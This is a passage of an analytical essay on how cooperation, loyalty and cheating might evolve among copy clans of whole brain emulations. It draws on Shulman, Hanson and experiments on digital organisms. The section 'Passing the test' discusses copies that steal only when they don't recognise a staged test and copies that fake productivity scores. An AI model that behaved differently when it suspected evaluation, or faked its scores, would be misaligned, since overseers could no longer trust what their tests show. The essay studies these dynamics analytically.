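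Shulman thinks some people may already be willing to be deleted if other copies of them live on. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. The survey question, like the *Star Trek* transporter, did not involve deleting one copy while another lives on. But a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could continue her life.

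Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to produce copies that care about each other. Suppose Ann is about to become two copies, Beth and Carol, and cares equally about both. If Beth could give up 10 to bring Carol 30, Ann would want her to do it. Beth would refuse if she cared only about her own future, so Ann would want to train herself or her descendants to care about sister copies.

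The most immediate benefit comes from starting each task from a snapshot of the emulation at its peak, which Shulman guesses could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Longer jobs need a new snapshot partway through. For example, an emulated lawyer could spend six hours reading a merger file and then save a snapshot. Forty copies could start from it, check ten pages each and stop running an hour later.

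Experiments in training could matter more, because their gains build on one another. A clan could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, and delete all but the best to free the hardware. The best copy would then be the starting point for the next round. Shulman gives no figures, but suppose 10,000 copies are trained differently and their productivity varies by 5% (one standard deviation). The best of them will typically be about 19% above average. Ten such rounds would make the lawyer nearly six times as productive if the gains compounded and the tests measured productivity perfectly. Real tests would be imperfect, so the gain would be smaller. The clan could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so this research would need copies who accept deletion, or an owner who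 ignores their objections. Methods that worked only on one person's brain would benefit only her clan, and so would add to its lead.

Shulman also expects such clans to solve problems of trust. Before copying somebody widely, a clan could put test copies through staged temptations and inspect their software to learn how loyal that snapshot was. Every new copy would start with the same loyalties, and regularly deleting copies would leave those loyalties little time to change.

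Copies that trusted one another could also limit their numbers to keep their wages up. Suppose a clan has trained an unusually good lawyer who costs 10 a day to run, and that with *N* copies at work each earns 110 − *N*/10 a day. The clan makes the most money with 500 copies, who earn 60 each and bring in a total surplus of 25,000 a day. A copy who secretly made one more would gain almost 50 a day from it, while the existing 500 would lose 0.1 each, or 50 in all. If every copy did this whenever it was profitable, the number would rise to 1,000 and the surplus would disappear, along with the money to pay for the training experiments. Patents might prevent this, but Shulman expects piracy to be tempting, because labour is a much larger share of business costs than software is. A clan whose members want the same thing can stop at 500 without having to enforce patents in court.

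Shulman's last example is war. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would see a 90% chance of dying as a strong reason not to attack. He argues that for a superorganism the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could replace its members as it built new hardware with the spoils. If its economy doubled every month, it would regain its old size in a little over three months.

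This assumes that the snapshots survive and that the 90% is certain. A clan with a real chance of losing every snapshot would be risking everything, which is a bad bet for any lineage trying to last. A rival who understood this would target the storage sites. So superorganisms could fear casualties much less than we do and still be possible to deter.

### How competition would spread them

Shulman expects superorganisms to take over an unregulated market because wages there would be close to subsistence. Suppose a day's work earns 11 and the hardware for it costs 10. A superorganism that gets 20% more work out of the same hardware earns 13.2 a day. It can bid the price of hardware up to 12 and still expand, while lawyers who earn 11 can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. A small advantage is therefore enough, unless the others have savings.

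Selection can only favour a clan as a whole if the clan holds together. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on how individuals evolve, lists three things that let a group become a unit of selection: excluding outsiders who don't cooperate, policing its own members and suppressing competition between them. Regularly restarting copies from one snapshot would suppress much of this competition, because a copy who lives for a day has little time to build a rival lineage.

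Like Bostrom, Shulman expects a country that forbade these practices to fall behind its rivals, and thinks only a singleton could stop the process. He adds that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to build. A government could staff its police and army with copies of one tested snapshot, in principle as many as the rest of the population. It could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to keep a tyranny in power permanently.

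Two clans that distrust each other could also enforce a treaty together by sending mixed teams to inspect both territories. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code anybody could read. They would all see the same sensor data, and each could raise an alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, which would make it hard to send secrets in code. The program would then return the inspectors to their saved states, so neither clan would need to fear that they had learned something useful for an attack. The scheme depends on nobody finding a security flaw in the program.

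### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thinks Shulman makes a general argument that evolution leads to superorganisms and a narrower one that emulations are especially suited to forming them. He finds both too optimistic about what shared values can do.

Against the general argument, he points out that organisms and organisations mostly share values at small scales. The parts of one animal's brain are more united than a family or a species, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. He suspects Shulman of imagining that a mind's values are like a small file, with a million identical copies being no harder to store than a million different versions. But values may be mixed up with everything else a mind has learned. As the parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change, and finding and correcting the differences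 could take a lot of work. Shared values may also be less useful than they seem, since people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly.

Hanson's comparison with nations is weaker for copies than for people. Citizens of a nation have a relatedness close to zero, while members of a fresh copy clan have a relatedness of 1, so the past failures of nations are little evidence about clans. But high relatedness doesn't guarantee cooperation. Many aphids clone themselves for much of the year, yet only a small minority of species produce soldiers that defend the colony. Helping also has to benefit the recipient more than it harms the helper.

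A commenter under Hanson's post argued that the content of copies' values matters more than whether they share them. A thousand copies of an egoist won't cooperate, because they all agree that the individual comes first. In the discussion thread *[LINK] Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, another reader doubted that the parts of a future civilisation would evolve separately, because information travels fast and the parts could pool what they learned. Pooling facts may be much easier than keeping values aligned, though. Shulman replied that his paper concerns what would happen if emulation came first, which he considers unlikely.

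Hanson makes two objections to the narrower argument. First, a clan that allows only brief copies of one central emulation will innovate less, because copies who adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge back into one mind, and the emulation who is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Second, evolution and culture have long been making people suited to loyal teams, so pushing further in that direction would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

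Hanson's objection about specialists is less damaging than it looks, because Shulman's proposal lets a clan take new snapshots after training. The clan could save its tax lawyer and its shipping lawyer separately and restart each from her own snapshot. If both had trained for three years since they split, their relatedness in the 5% model would be about 0.74, and selection would still favor helping whenever the benefit was at least 36% larger than the cost. The clan would have to test each specialist's loyalty after her training, and Hanson is right that this could become expensive with thousands of specialities. His second objection is harder to judge because nobody knows whether more loyalty would make people less inventive, though a clan that could test millions of candidates might find some who are both.

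Hanson's most important claim is that property, contracts and trade can secure most of the gains Shulman describes cheaply. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers displaced them, without anyone needing to be devoted to the village. Emulations could do better, because a copy can agree to the terms of her life before it starts. She might begin with a certain amount of money and accept that her life ends when she can no longer pay for hardware. Selection would favour people who keep such agreements peacefully, but that takes much less than devotion to a clan. Even copies who trust their sisters would need a legal system to protect them from theft or enslavement by other clans, and extending it to dealings within a clan would add little expense.

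Contracts seem to work for short-lived workers. The lawyer who checks ten pages needs to have agreed to end after an hour, and the owner of the hardware can then turn it off. Contracts also work for many training experiments, if the subjects consented before being copied. They are less useful for limiting copying, because a court has to find an illegal copy before it can act, and they are no use in a war between powers that recognise no common court. Shulman's case is therefore strongest where enforcement is weak. A loyal clan might also be harder to rob, though Shulman does not make this point. A stolen copy who cares about the clan might refuse to work for the thief, while one who cares only about her own pay could be bribed.

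Hanson and Shulman also disagree about scale. Hanson concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours, and that there is no "coordinate-by-values free lunch". He later added that workers who do a certain range of tasks would probably all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it a bit easier to coordinate, but he saw no reason for this to extend to larger scales. In *The Age of Em*, however, he expects roughly a thousand copy clans to dominate the population of emulations. If there were billions of emulations, an average clan would have millions of members, and a single group of identically trained workers could be very large. On these assumptions, groups with shared values may be much larger than Hanson suggests, though still nothing close to a single group that runs the world.

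### Copies who decide alike

Copies could also cooperate without caring about one another. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld suggests making 19 copies of an emulation and letting all twenty play a donation game. Suppose each player can pay 10 to give every other player 2. If all twenty pay, each receives 38 and ends up 28 ahead. But no player's payment affects what the others do, so selfish players who reason only about the effects of their choices will keep their 10, and nobody will gain anything.

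Some decision theorists think she should reason differently. Her copies are thinking about the same problem with the same mind, so if she decides to pay, they probably will too. Let *q* be how much more likely each of the others is to pay if she pays than if she doesn't. On this view, paying is worthwhile if

19 × 2 × *q* > 10

which means that *q* must be above about 0.26. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with *q* in place of *r*, but the two work differently. Hamilton's rule predicts which behaviour will spread over many rounds of copying, even among individuals who never think about it. The argument about *q* is a reason that a selfish emulation could act on today, if she accepts it.

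For people, this is mostly a thought experiment, and some theorists deny that anyone could set it up. Oesterheld expects emulations to take it more seriously, because most of them would have recent copies and deal with those copies often.

Twin studies give a little evidence about how closely the decisions of similar minds match. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015) asked 98 pairs of identical twins how many of 20 points they would put into a pot shared with three anonymous players. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point returned 0.4 points to its giver. The correlation between twins' contributions was 0.05, where 1 would mean that their choices always matched. It rose to 0.21 when the twins decided what they would do if the others gave nearly everything. Seventy-three participants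 played a similar game online about three years later, and their contributions correlated at 0.24 with their own earlier ones. If the same figure held for the yes-or-no choice in the donation game, *q* would be 0.24 and donating would be just short of worthwhile.

Fresh copies would be much more alike than this. They would share memories and mood as well as genes, and would be answering the same question on the same day. But the study suggests that decisions about cooperation are noisy and that the likeness could fade within a few years. The noise matters less for Hamilton's rule, because relatedness depends on the inherited disposition and not on whether two people make the same choice on one occasion.

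Twins treat each other differently from strangers. Segal and Hershberger (1999, *Cooperation and competition between twins*) had pairs of twins play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins, according to *Social development of twins*. They may have done so out of affection or because each expected the other to think the same way, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

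Oesterheld doubts that this kind of reasoning would matter much in practice. That seems right for copies who deal with each other every day, since they would already have affection, reputation and contracts to rely on. It might matter more to copies who can't communicate or punish one another, such as a thousand one-hour workers who each decide whether to do a careful job.

### Two experiments on digital organisms

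Nobody can test this on emulations, but researchers have watched cooperation evolve among simple programs. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied how accurately altruists need to choose whom they help. They filled a grid of 3,600 cells with self-copying programs, all identical and 100 instructions long. When two programs reproduced, they swapped stretches of code, and each instruction had a 0.75% chance of mutating. These mutations could make a program give energy to a neighbour. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and programs with more energy ran and copied themselves faster. A program could donate at most 100 times. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 50 times.

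In one experiment, programs could help either a parent or child, or a random neighbour. Selection favoured helping family, and the average program donated almost 100 times. The instruction to help random neighbours spread less than an instruction that did nothing. A later experiment added an instruction that helped only neighbours with at least about 85% of the same code. It largely replaced help for family, with about 90 donations per program compared with fewer than 10 to family, because relatives had often inherited different code. In the first experiment, more than a third of the donations to family had gone to programs below the 85% threshold.

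Helping by similarity at first beat the "green beard" method, which should have been the most accurate. Biologists use this name for a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others who have the mark. In the experiment, a program counted as marked if it carried the green-beard instruction and had used it at least once. A program that donated once got as much green-beard help as one that donated a hundred times, so selection favoured doing the minimum. When Clune and colleagues raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, programs evolved to give about that many and hardly any more. At 100, green beards beat both helping family and helping by similarity. They also won when each program helped only those that donated exactly as often as it did. This last kind of cooperation stayed high for thousands of generations, even though donors and recipients differed in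 about half of their code.

A shared name and childhood would be a poor guide to whom a copy should help. A lawyer's copy that split off thirty years ago would share both, but might have become a swindler. A record of which snapshot each copy started from, and how long ago, would work better. A reliable record of how much each emulation actually helps others would work best, and would also identify strangers worth helping. Helping strangers on this basis fits Hanson's view better than Shulman's, since people already cooperate with strangers based on their records.

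The comparison has limits, though. The researchers gave the programs detectors that never made mistakes, and a program couldn't pretend to have donated, but an emulated lawyer could forge a record or talk her way into a group. Each donation also gave the recipient ten times what the donor lost, and the results held only if this ratio was at least about three. Exact copies should help each other even when the benefit is much smaller.

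The other experiment compared 11 versions of selection, which differed in how an individual's score determined its number of offspring. In *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013) simulated 1,000 individuals with a single gene that made them either help a partner or refuse. Helping lowered the helper's score by 1 and raised the partner's by between 1.1 and 5, depending on the run. Relatedness varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Everyone refused at the start, and each run lasted 1,000 generations. The researchers ran every combination of benefit and relatedness 30 times under each version of selection.

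The table restates some of their conditions in terms of employers who decide which emulations to copy, for a benefit three times the cost.

| Whom employers copy | Helpers can spread among refusers if | Refusers can spread among helpers if |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to output | *r* > 1/3 | *r* < 1/3 |
| The best of two chosen at random | *r* > 1/2 | *r* < 1/2 |
| The best of five chosen at random | *r* > 1/5 | *r* < 4/5 |
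| The top 80%, all equally | *r* > 4/5 | *r* < 1/5 |
| The top 20%, all equally | *r* > 1/5 | *r* < 4/5 |

The first row is Hamilton's rule. The third row can be explained with one rare helper in a population of refusers, who all get the same score. If her partner is also a helper, which happens with probability *r*, she beats every refuser and gets about five times the average number of copies. If her partner refuses, she comes last and gets none. So helpers average 5 × *r* copies, and they increase if *r* is above 1/5. The size of the benefit doesn't matter as long as it exceeds the cost, because the number of copies she gets doesn't depend on how much she wins by. The simulations matched the predicted thresholds closely.

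Exact copies cooperate under every method in the table, so employers' selection method would matter mainly after copies had grown apart. In the 5% model, relatedness falls to 4/5 after about two years and to 1/5 after almost sixteen. If employers dropped only the worst fifth of workers, helping could not start between copies who had split more than about two years earlier. If they copied only the best of five, it could start between copies who had split fifteen years earlier, although refusers would survive alongside the helpers. Lichocki and colleagues suggest that cooperation may originate more easily in harsh environments for this reason. This partly supports Shulman's expectation that fierce competition would favour cooperative clans, but it also suggests that some cheats could survive such competition.

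The simulated individuals never learned who had helped them, and the researchers fixed relatedness in advance instead of letting it evolve. Real employers might also copy whole teams. An emulation who refused to help and outperformed her colleagues at their expense would then gain much less, because her share of the next order would depend on the team's output.

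## Cheating within and between copy clans

The refusers in Lichocki and colleagues' simulations could do harm only by withholding help. Emulations would have more ways to cheat. A copy might change after she splits off and exploit sisters who still help her. A whole clan might stay loyal internally and cheat its customers. Somebody might steal a saved snapshot and run it without permission. In each case the cheat benefits from an arrangement without contributing a share to it, but a remedy for one kind of cheating may not prevent the others. For instance, devotion to the clan would make a copy honest with her sisters and perhaps less honest with everyone else.

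### A copy who turns on her sisters

The best-studied cheating among near-identical individuals occurs among the cells of an animal's body. These cells descend from one fertilised egg, so their relatedness is 1 apart from new mutations. Most of them work for the body and die with it. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) treats cancer as cheating in this arrangement and lists five kinds of cooperation that cancer disrupts. The paper covers only living things, so the last column of the table is an inference.

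| What cells do for the body | How cancer cells cheat | What a disloyal copy might do |
|---|---|---|
| Divide only when needed | Divide without limit | Make copies without permission |
| Die when damaged or surplus | Survive | Avoid deletion |
| Do specialised work | Lose their specialised form | Draw pay but neglect her job |
| Share food and oxygen | Take more than their share | Take extra hardware or money |
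| Maintain their surroundings | Break down the surrounding tissue | Falsify the clan's records |

High relatedness does not rule out cheating within a clan, because Hamilton's rule depends on how likely sisters are to share the readiness to help. When a copy first turns selfish, none of her sisters share her selfishness. Suppose each copy spends 10 a day on helping and receives help worth 30. The selfish copy saves the 10 and still receives the 30. If she can spend the savings on making copies of herself, her share of the clan grows. Once her descendants have taken over, the help stops, and everyone is 20 a day worse off.

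A new clan has no selfish copies at first, but larger clans tend to produce one sooner. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per day of turning selfish, a clan of 1,000 has about a 31% chance of producing a cheat within a year, while a clan of a million produces about one a day.

Large animals suggest that a clan could grow large without being destroyed by cheaters. Elephants have roughly 100 times as many cells as humans but don't get proportionally more cancer, perhaps because large animals have evolved more checks on it. Cells with damaged DNA can kill themselves, for example, and the immune system destroys others. Aktipis and colleagues also note that some tissues, such as the lining of the gut, consist of small pockets with a few stem cells each, so a mutant cell has trouble spreading beyond its own pocket. A clan could similarly give each team of twenty its own budget and hardware,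 so that a selfish copy could exploit only its nineteen teammates.

Almost every animal also starts from a single cell, which separates cheats from the cells they would exploit. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested how much this matters in a fungus whose threads can fuse with their neighbours' to form a shared colony. They kept eight cultures of the normal strain and eight of a mutant that couldn't fuse, and moved spores to fresh food 31 times. Spore production didn't change significantly in the mutant cultures, but it fell in all eight cultures that could fuse, on average to a third of its original level. Cheats had evolved that produced few spores when grown alone but did well in shared colonies. Both strains passed through a single-celled stage at every transfer, so a single-celled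 start protected cooperation only if colonies grown from different cells didn't fuse.

Restarting copies from a saved snapshot resembles starting from a single cell. A lawyer who turns selfish during the day can still do damage until the evening, but later copies don't inherit her selfishness. But if a clan restarts its tax lawyers and its shipping lawyers from separate snapshots and pools their earnings, the tax lawyers can live off the shipping lawyers, much as the fungal cheats lived off their neighbours.

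Resetting also fails if the snapshot comes from a copy who has already changed. Shulman's scheme needs new snapshots after each round of training. At the rate assumed above, a clan that trains 1,000 specialists for a year each has a 31% chance that at least one turns selfish before her snapshot. Every later copy made from that snapshot would then start out selfish.

A cheat could also escape the reset by copying herself to hardware that the clan doesn't control. Clans are more vulnerable to this than bodies are, because a tumour normally dies with its host, along with whatever helped it grow. A copy who left with the clan's money could found her own lineage, and her descendants would inherit the habits that helped her get away.

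### Clans that cheat their customers

Suppose a lawyer can save 10 by skipping a check that her client pays for. If *g* is what she gains, *p* the chance that the client finds out and *F* the penalty, cheating pays when

*g* > *p* × *F*

Suppose a cheater gains 10 each time she cheats, with a 5% chance of being caught and a penalty of 100. Her expected loss is 5, so she comes out 5 ahead on average. Honesty would be the better choice if the chance of detection rose above 10% or the penalty rose above 200.

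Suppose the lawyer belongs to a clan of 50, and each of the 50 must pay 100 if a client catches any one of them. The clan's expected loss is 50 × 100 × 0.05 = 250, against a gain of 10. The clan would benefit from spending up to 240 to prevent the offence, and its members are well placed to do so because they know one another's habits and can inspect one another's records.

The lawyer's own expected loss is still only 5, so joint liability won't stop her from cheating if she cares only about herself and nobody is watching. Even slight concern for her sisters' losses could change that. Cheating costs the other 49 a total of 245 on average, so by Hamilton's rule selection favours honesty once relatedness is above about 2%. In the earlier model, where copies have a 5% chance per year of losing their inherited attitude, they would stay above that level for 38 years after they split.

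The calculation also assumes that the court multiplies the penalty by the size of the clan. If the court instead divides a single penalty of 100 among the 50 copies, the cheat's own expected loss falls from 5 to 0.10, and she has more reason to cheat than if she were liable alone. *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci, 2003) models a similar problem in ancient families, which owned property together and paid together for a member's crimes. The offender kept the whole benefit and bore only a share of the cost, so in the model members of larger clans commit more crimes and put less effort into the clan's security. Members of richer clans do the same, because the money they lose matters less to them. Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci think this helped to bring about individual responsibility as groups grew larger and wealthier.

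The model assumes that clan members don't care about one another's losses, so it fits copies who have drifted apart better than recently made ones. Still, a clan of millions would have a problem the model shows. An inspection that costs 20 and prevents one offence saves the clan of 50 far more than that, but saves each member only 5, so self-interested members will leave it to somebody else.

Hanson proposed in 1994 that lenders could refuse to lend to an emulation if any other copy in her family had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole. Either arrangement would have to be legal. If a copy borrows 1,000 and disappears with it, and access to loans is worth 30 a year to each of 50 copies, a boycott would cost the family 1,500 a year, more than the copy took. Joint liability also suits loans because a lender always knows when somebody hasn't paid. It is harder to tell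 whether she defaulted deliberately, but emulations might make that easier. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests consulting an archived copy from just before the event to find out what the person knew and intended.

If one of 50 copies deliberately defaults on a loan, that is evidence about the other 49, because they all started with the same character. A rival lender would therefore have reason to be wary of them even if it didn't care about punishing anyone, and would be less tempted to break a boycott of the whole group than if the 49 were ordinary innocent people. The evidence gets weaker the longer ago the copies split.

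Plants use a similar boycott. According to *Microbial Primer* (West and Griffin, 2024), soybeans and their relatives house bacteria in root nodules and receive nitrogen from them. If the bacteria in a nodule stop supplying nitrogen, the plant cuts off resources to that nodule.

Hanson adds in a footnote that if the punishment is a fine, families could buy insurance against their members' crimes. That would protect innocent copies, but it would also remove their reason to watch their sisters, unless the insurer charged careless families more. Without insurance, a copy with nothing to lose could use joint liability to extort money from her sisters by threatening to commit a crime.

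A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating a whole copy family as one legal person, with one vote and shared guilt, free to govern itself as it liked. Another asked how the law would distinguish an exact copy from someone who is practically a child of the family, and what would stop a family from abusing its members. The first commenter suggested something like child protection services and a yearly quota of copies who could leave. The worry about abuse seems reasonable in light of ancient law. Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci report that clans usually treated harm done by one member to another as a misfortune, because punishing the offender would have added a second loss to the first.

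Large clans would have reputations to protect even without such laws. Hanson expects the thousand or so most successful clans to be known to everyone by a single name, such as "John", so if one John were dishonest, every other John would lose some business. He is more worried about nepotism. An inspector who goes easy on her own copies takes no bribe and may not think she is cheating. He expects such favouritism to make people rely less on experts.

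### Stolen copies

Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who obtained one copy of an emulation could make millions more and torture them into working. He expected some emulations to prefer physical bodies, with skulls that would destroy their contents if someone broke in, and to avoid travelling as files without strong encryption. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that emulations would also fear exposed secrets and lost investments, although he thinks a few would let anyone copy and run them.

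A thief would gain little by stealing an ordinary worker. If she earns 12 a day and costs 10 to run, a thief who doesn't pay her gains only 2 a day. Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery for this reason. A thief would gain more by stealing from a clan that has trained an unusually good lawyer and limits the number of copies. In the earlier example, 500 copies earned 60 a day each. A thief who ran 100 more would push pay down to 50 and make 40 a day on each, or 4,000 in all, while the clan would lose 5,000 a day. If the police had a 1% chance each day of finding the operation, it would run for 100 days on average and make 400,000, so the penalty would have to exceed that to deter the thief.

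Better detection would help more than larger penalties if thieves have little money to lose. *Rules* describes a way to search private computers without exposing their contents. A police emulation looks through the data in isolation, reports only whether she found a crime, and then ends. If such searches raised the daily chance of discovery to 10%, the thief's expected takings would fall to 40,000. The searches would not help against a thief in a country that refused to allow them.

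A stolen copy who is loyal to her clan might refuse to work for a thief, but the thief doesn't have to tell her that she was stolen. Hanson expects emulations to spend time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, so a thief could show a stolen one-day worker her usual office and give her ordinary contracts to draft. She would expect to remember nothing the next day. The short lives that keep a clan loyal would therefore also make its members convenient to steal. This is an inference. A clan could make the trick harder by having each worker exchange a secret with headquarters before starting.

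Widespread theft of snapshots could also change which traits become common. Free lineages do better if they guard theirs, but thieves would copy people who were easy to steal, preferring those who worked hard without asking questions. If the law failed badly enough, a large part of the population could descend from a few careless and obedient people. These descendants would own nothing, and like the domesticated animals Boudry and Friederich describe, they would have owners who decided which of them reproduced.

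### Why a few cheats survive

Cheats do best when almost everybody else is honest, because nearly every client they meet is worth exploiting and few clients check. As cheats become common, they meet one another more often and clients become suspicious.

Suppose a client loses 20 if her lawyer cheats, and can prevent this by paying 1 to have the work checked. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of lawyers cheat. If fewer do, clients stop checking and cheats multiply. If more do, clients all check and cheats lose business, so the share of cheats moves back towards 5%. If inspecting another emulation's records cost only 0.20, the share would be near 1%. Heavier penalties would do little to reduce cheating in this example, because clients would respond by checking less often.

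In one fungus culture studied by Bastiaans and colleagues, cheats had an advantage only while they were rare, and they stayed rare. In another, they always had an advantage and took over completely. After ten more transfers, cheats and cooperators still coexisted in seven of the eight cultures that could fuse. Cheats among emulations could also stay rare or take over, depending on whether anyone responds when they become common.

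West and Griffin describe how cheating can end cooperation among bacteria that infect the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. These bacteria release molecules that collect iron, and any nearby cell can use them. Cells that absorb the molecules without making them gradually replace the makers. The remaining bacteria then switch to a private way of getting iron, which seems to be less efficient but can't be exploited by cheats. The equivalent for emulations would be clans that stopped buying legal work from one another and had their own copies do it, though less well.

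However, success in a mixed population doesn't prove cheating. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* describes social amoebae that researchers kept at low relatedness for ten rounds. The same three of eight strains increased every time, but they did not cheat the other five as a group when mixed with them. A copy clan that grows quickly among unrelated emulations may likewise be good at its work rather than cheating.

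### Passing the test

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* suggests staging temptations to steal, but these would catch only some kinds of thief. Suppose that of 10,000 candidates, 9,900 are loyal, 50 steal whenever they can, and 50 steal unless they recognise a test. The test removes the 50 who always steal and leaves only thieves who are good at recognising tests, so repeating it removes nobody else. If the remaining thieves also do a little better than their honest colleagues, they will spread.

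Hanson makes a similar point about the law in *Rules*. Where enforcement is weak, competition selects for cheating that fakes success as well as for honest success. Choosing the best copy for further training would make this happen much faster. If one copy in 10,000 learns to fake her productivity score, she ranks first and the whole next generation is copied from her. The trait takes over in one round, whereas it would have needed dozens to spread through ordinary copying.

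Testers of emulations would still have an advantage over testers of people, because they could run copies of one snapshot through thousands of situations, and no copy would remember the situations the others faced.

Tests can also deter cheats they don't expose. If a copy gains 10 from a real theft, loses 100 if the theft turns out to be a test, and can't tell the difference, she loses on average by stealing once more than one opportunity in eleven is a test. If she recognises nine tests out of ten, more than half of all opportunities have to be tests to deter her. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to be especially loyal because they suspect a simulation. The clan learns little from such behaviour about what a copy would do if she were certain that nobody was watching, but the behaviour is useful as long as she is never certain.

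### Cheating and cleverness

If cheats learn to hide and others learn to find them, both sides may get cleverer. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested this idea with populations of 50 small neural networks, programs made of simple connected units called nodes. Every network repeatedly played a game against each of the others in its population. Some populations played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players scored 6 points if they cooperated and 2 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it scored 1 and the other scored 7. Other populations played the snowdrift game, which is like two drivers stuck on a snowy road. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather do it alone than stay stuck.

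Each network received its own score and its opponent's from the previous round and output its probability of cooperating in the next. A network with no internal nodes either always cooperated or always refused. Mutations could give a network as many as ten nodes for calculation and ten for memory, but each node slightly reduced its score. Networks with higher scores had more offspring. The researchers ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations, producing about 50 million networks in all.

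To measure growth in network size, McNally and colleagues checked whether larger networks outscored smaller ones in each generation after a penalty for their extra nodes. Larger networks had the greatest advantage when cooperation had begun to rise from a low level. When every network always refuses to cooperate, a network gains nothing by remembering what its opponent did. Once some cooperate, a network gains by working out which ones do, and by fooling those that are trying to work it out. Some networks evolved to copy their opponent's last move or to forgive a single betrayal. Others cooperated at first and then exploited their partners.

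These strategies also drove further growth in network size. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when at least half of all moves were cooperative, the advantage of size rose with the number of networks that played roughly tit for tat (a correlation of 0.55). When cooperation was rarer, the correlation was slightly negative. Cooperation went through cycles. Networks that responded to their opponents made it common. Networks that cooperated unconditionally then spread because they needed fewer resources, and new exploiters could easily take advantage of them. McNally told LiveScience, in an interview that appears in Scientific American's *Cooperative Neural Networks Suggest How Intelligence Evolved*, that greater intelligence leads to more sophisticated cooperation and more sophisticated cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average, while in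 the snowdrift game size made almost no difference.

The experiment is only a rough guide to emulations. The networks couldn't refuse to play, consult a record of past behaviour or punish anyone except by refusing to cooperate. Early emulations couldn't add neurons, so selection would work by copying people who were already shrewd. But the mechanism seems likely to apply to trade between clans, where cooperation is valuable and partners are not relatives.

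Selection for the ability to detect cheats should be weaker inside a clan. McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness may hold back the evolution of intelligence, because unconditional cooperation spreads and nobody needs to keep track of who deserves it. In a 2025 simulation, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues found that cooperation emerged among agents that helped those they inferred to be like themselves (*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*). Copies could very easily make that inference about one another. An outsider with a stolen copy could exploit this trust, so the clan would need reliable records of where each copy had been.

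## How two emulations could be recombined

A clan that only copies itself can use only the improvements that arise among its own members. Most animals and plants mix the genes of two parents at least some of the time, which lets useful changes from separate families combine in one child. Recombination among emulations would mean making a new mind from parts or traits of two or more existing ones. Whether this is possible depends largely on how well the parts of one brain can be matched to the parts of another.

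### Why mixing genes works

A woman carries two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent. When her body makes an egg, they line up and exchange matching stretches, so the egg gets a new mixture. This works because both versions have the same genes in the same order, so each stretch does the same job as the one it replaces. If the two line up badly, one chromosome can end up with an extra gene and the other with one missing, which is how many cases of red-green colour blindness begin. Mules are healthy but almost always sterile, largely because horse and donkey chromosomes don't pair up properly.

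Suppose the shipping branch of a clan of lawyers has developed unusual stamina, and the tax branch a knack for noticing when a client is lying. Nobody knows which connections in the brain are responsible, and neither trait can be taught. Suppose the knack has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of arising in the shipping branch too. Without mixing, the shipping branch will wait 1,000 rounds on average before it has both traits. The tax branch might not last that long. If stamina brings 10% more copying per round and the knack only 8%, the tax branch halves relative to the shipping branch about every 38 rounds. Mixing could combine the two traits before one branch displaces the other, an advantage biologists call the Fisher-Muller effect.

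Suppose someone can make offspring who take each trait at random from one branch or the other. On average, one in four will have both desired traits, and among twenty offspring, the chance that at least one has both is 99.7%. If hardware costs 10 a day per emulation, testing all twenty for a day costs 200. The clan can then delete those who lack either trait, if they have agreed to be deleted. Animals, by contrast, have to raise their offspring to find out how they turn out.

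The chance that an offspring inherits every useful trait falls as the number of traits grows. If the parents differ in ten useful traits, only one offspring in 1,024 will have them all. The example also assumes that one day is enough to reveal stamina and the ability to spot liars, and that the top scorer isn't just the best at faking. A large clan has less to gain from recombination, because by trying a hundred times as many variations it can expect to find the skill on its own in about ten rounds.

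Traits also have to work well together. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Gilestro (2026) simulated populations in which the value of one trait depended on which others came with it. Two successful parents could then have offspring worse than either, and the best amount of mixing fell as traits became more interdependent. Where mixing without selection lost the benefit of recombination, breeding many candidates and keeping the best restored it. Being able to test and delete candidates using few resources would therefore help emulations even more than the one-in-four example suggests.

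### What corresponds in two brains

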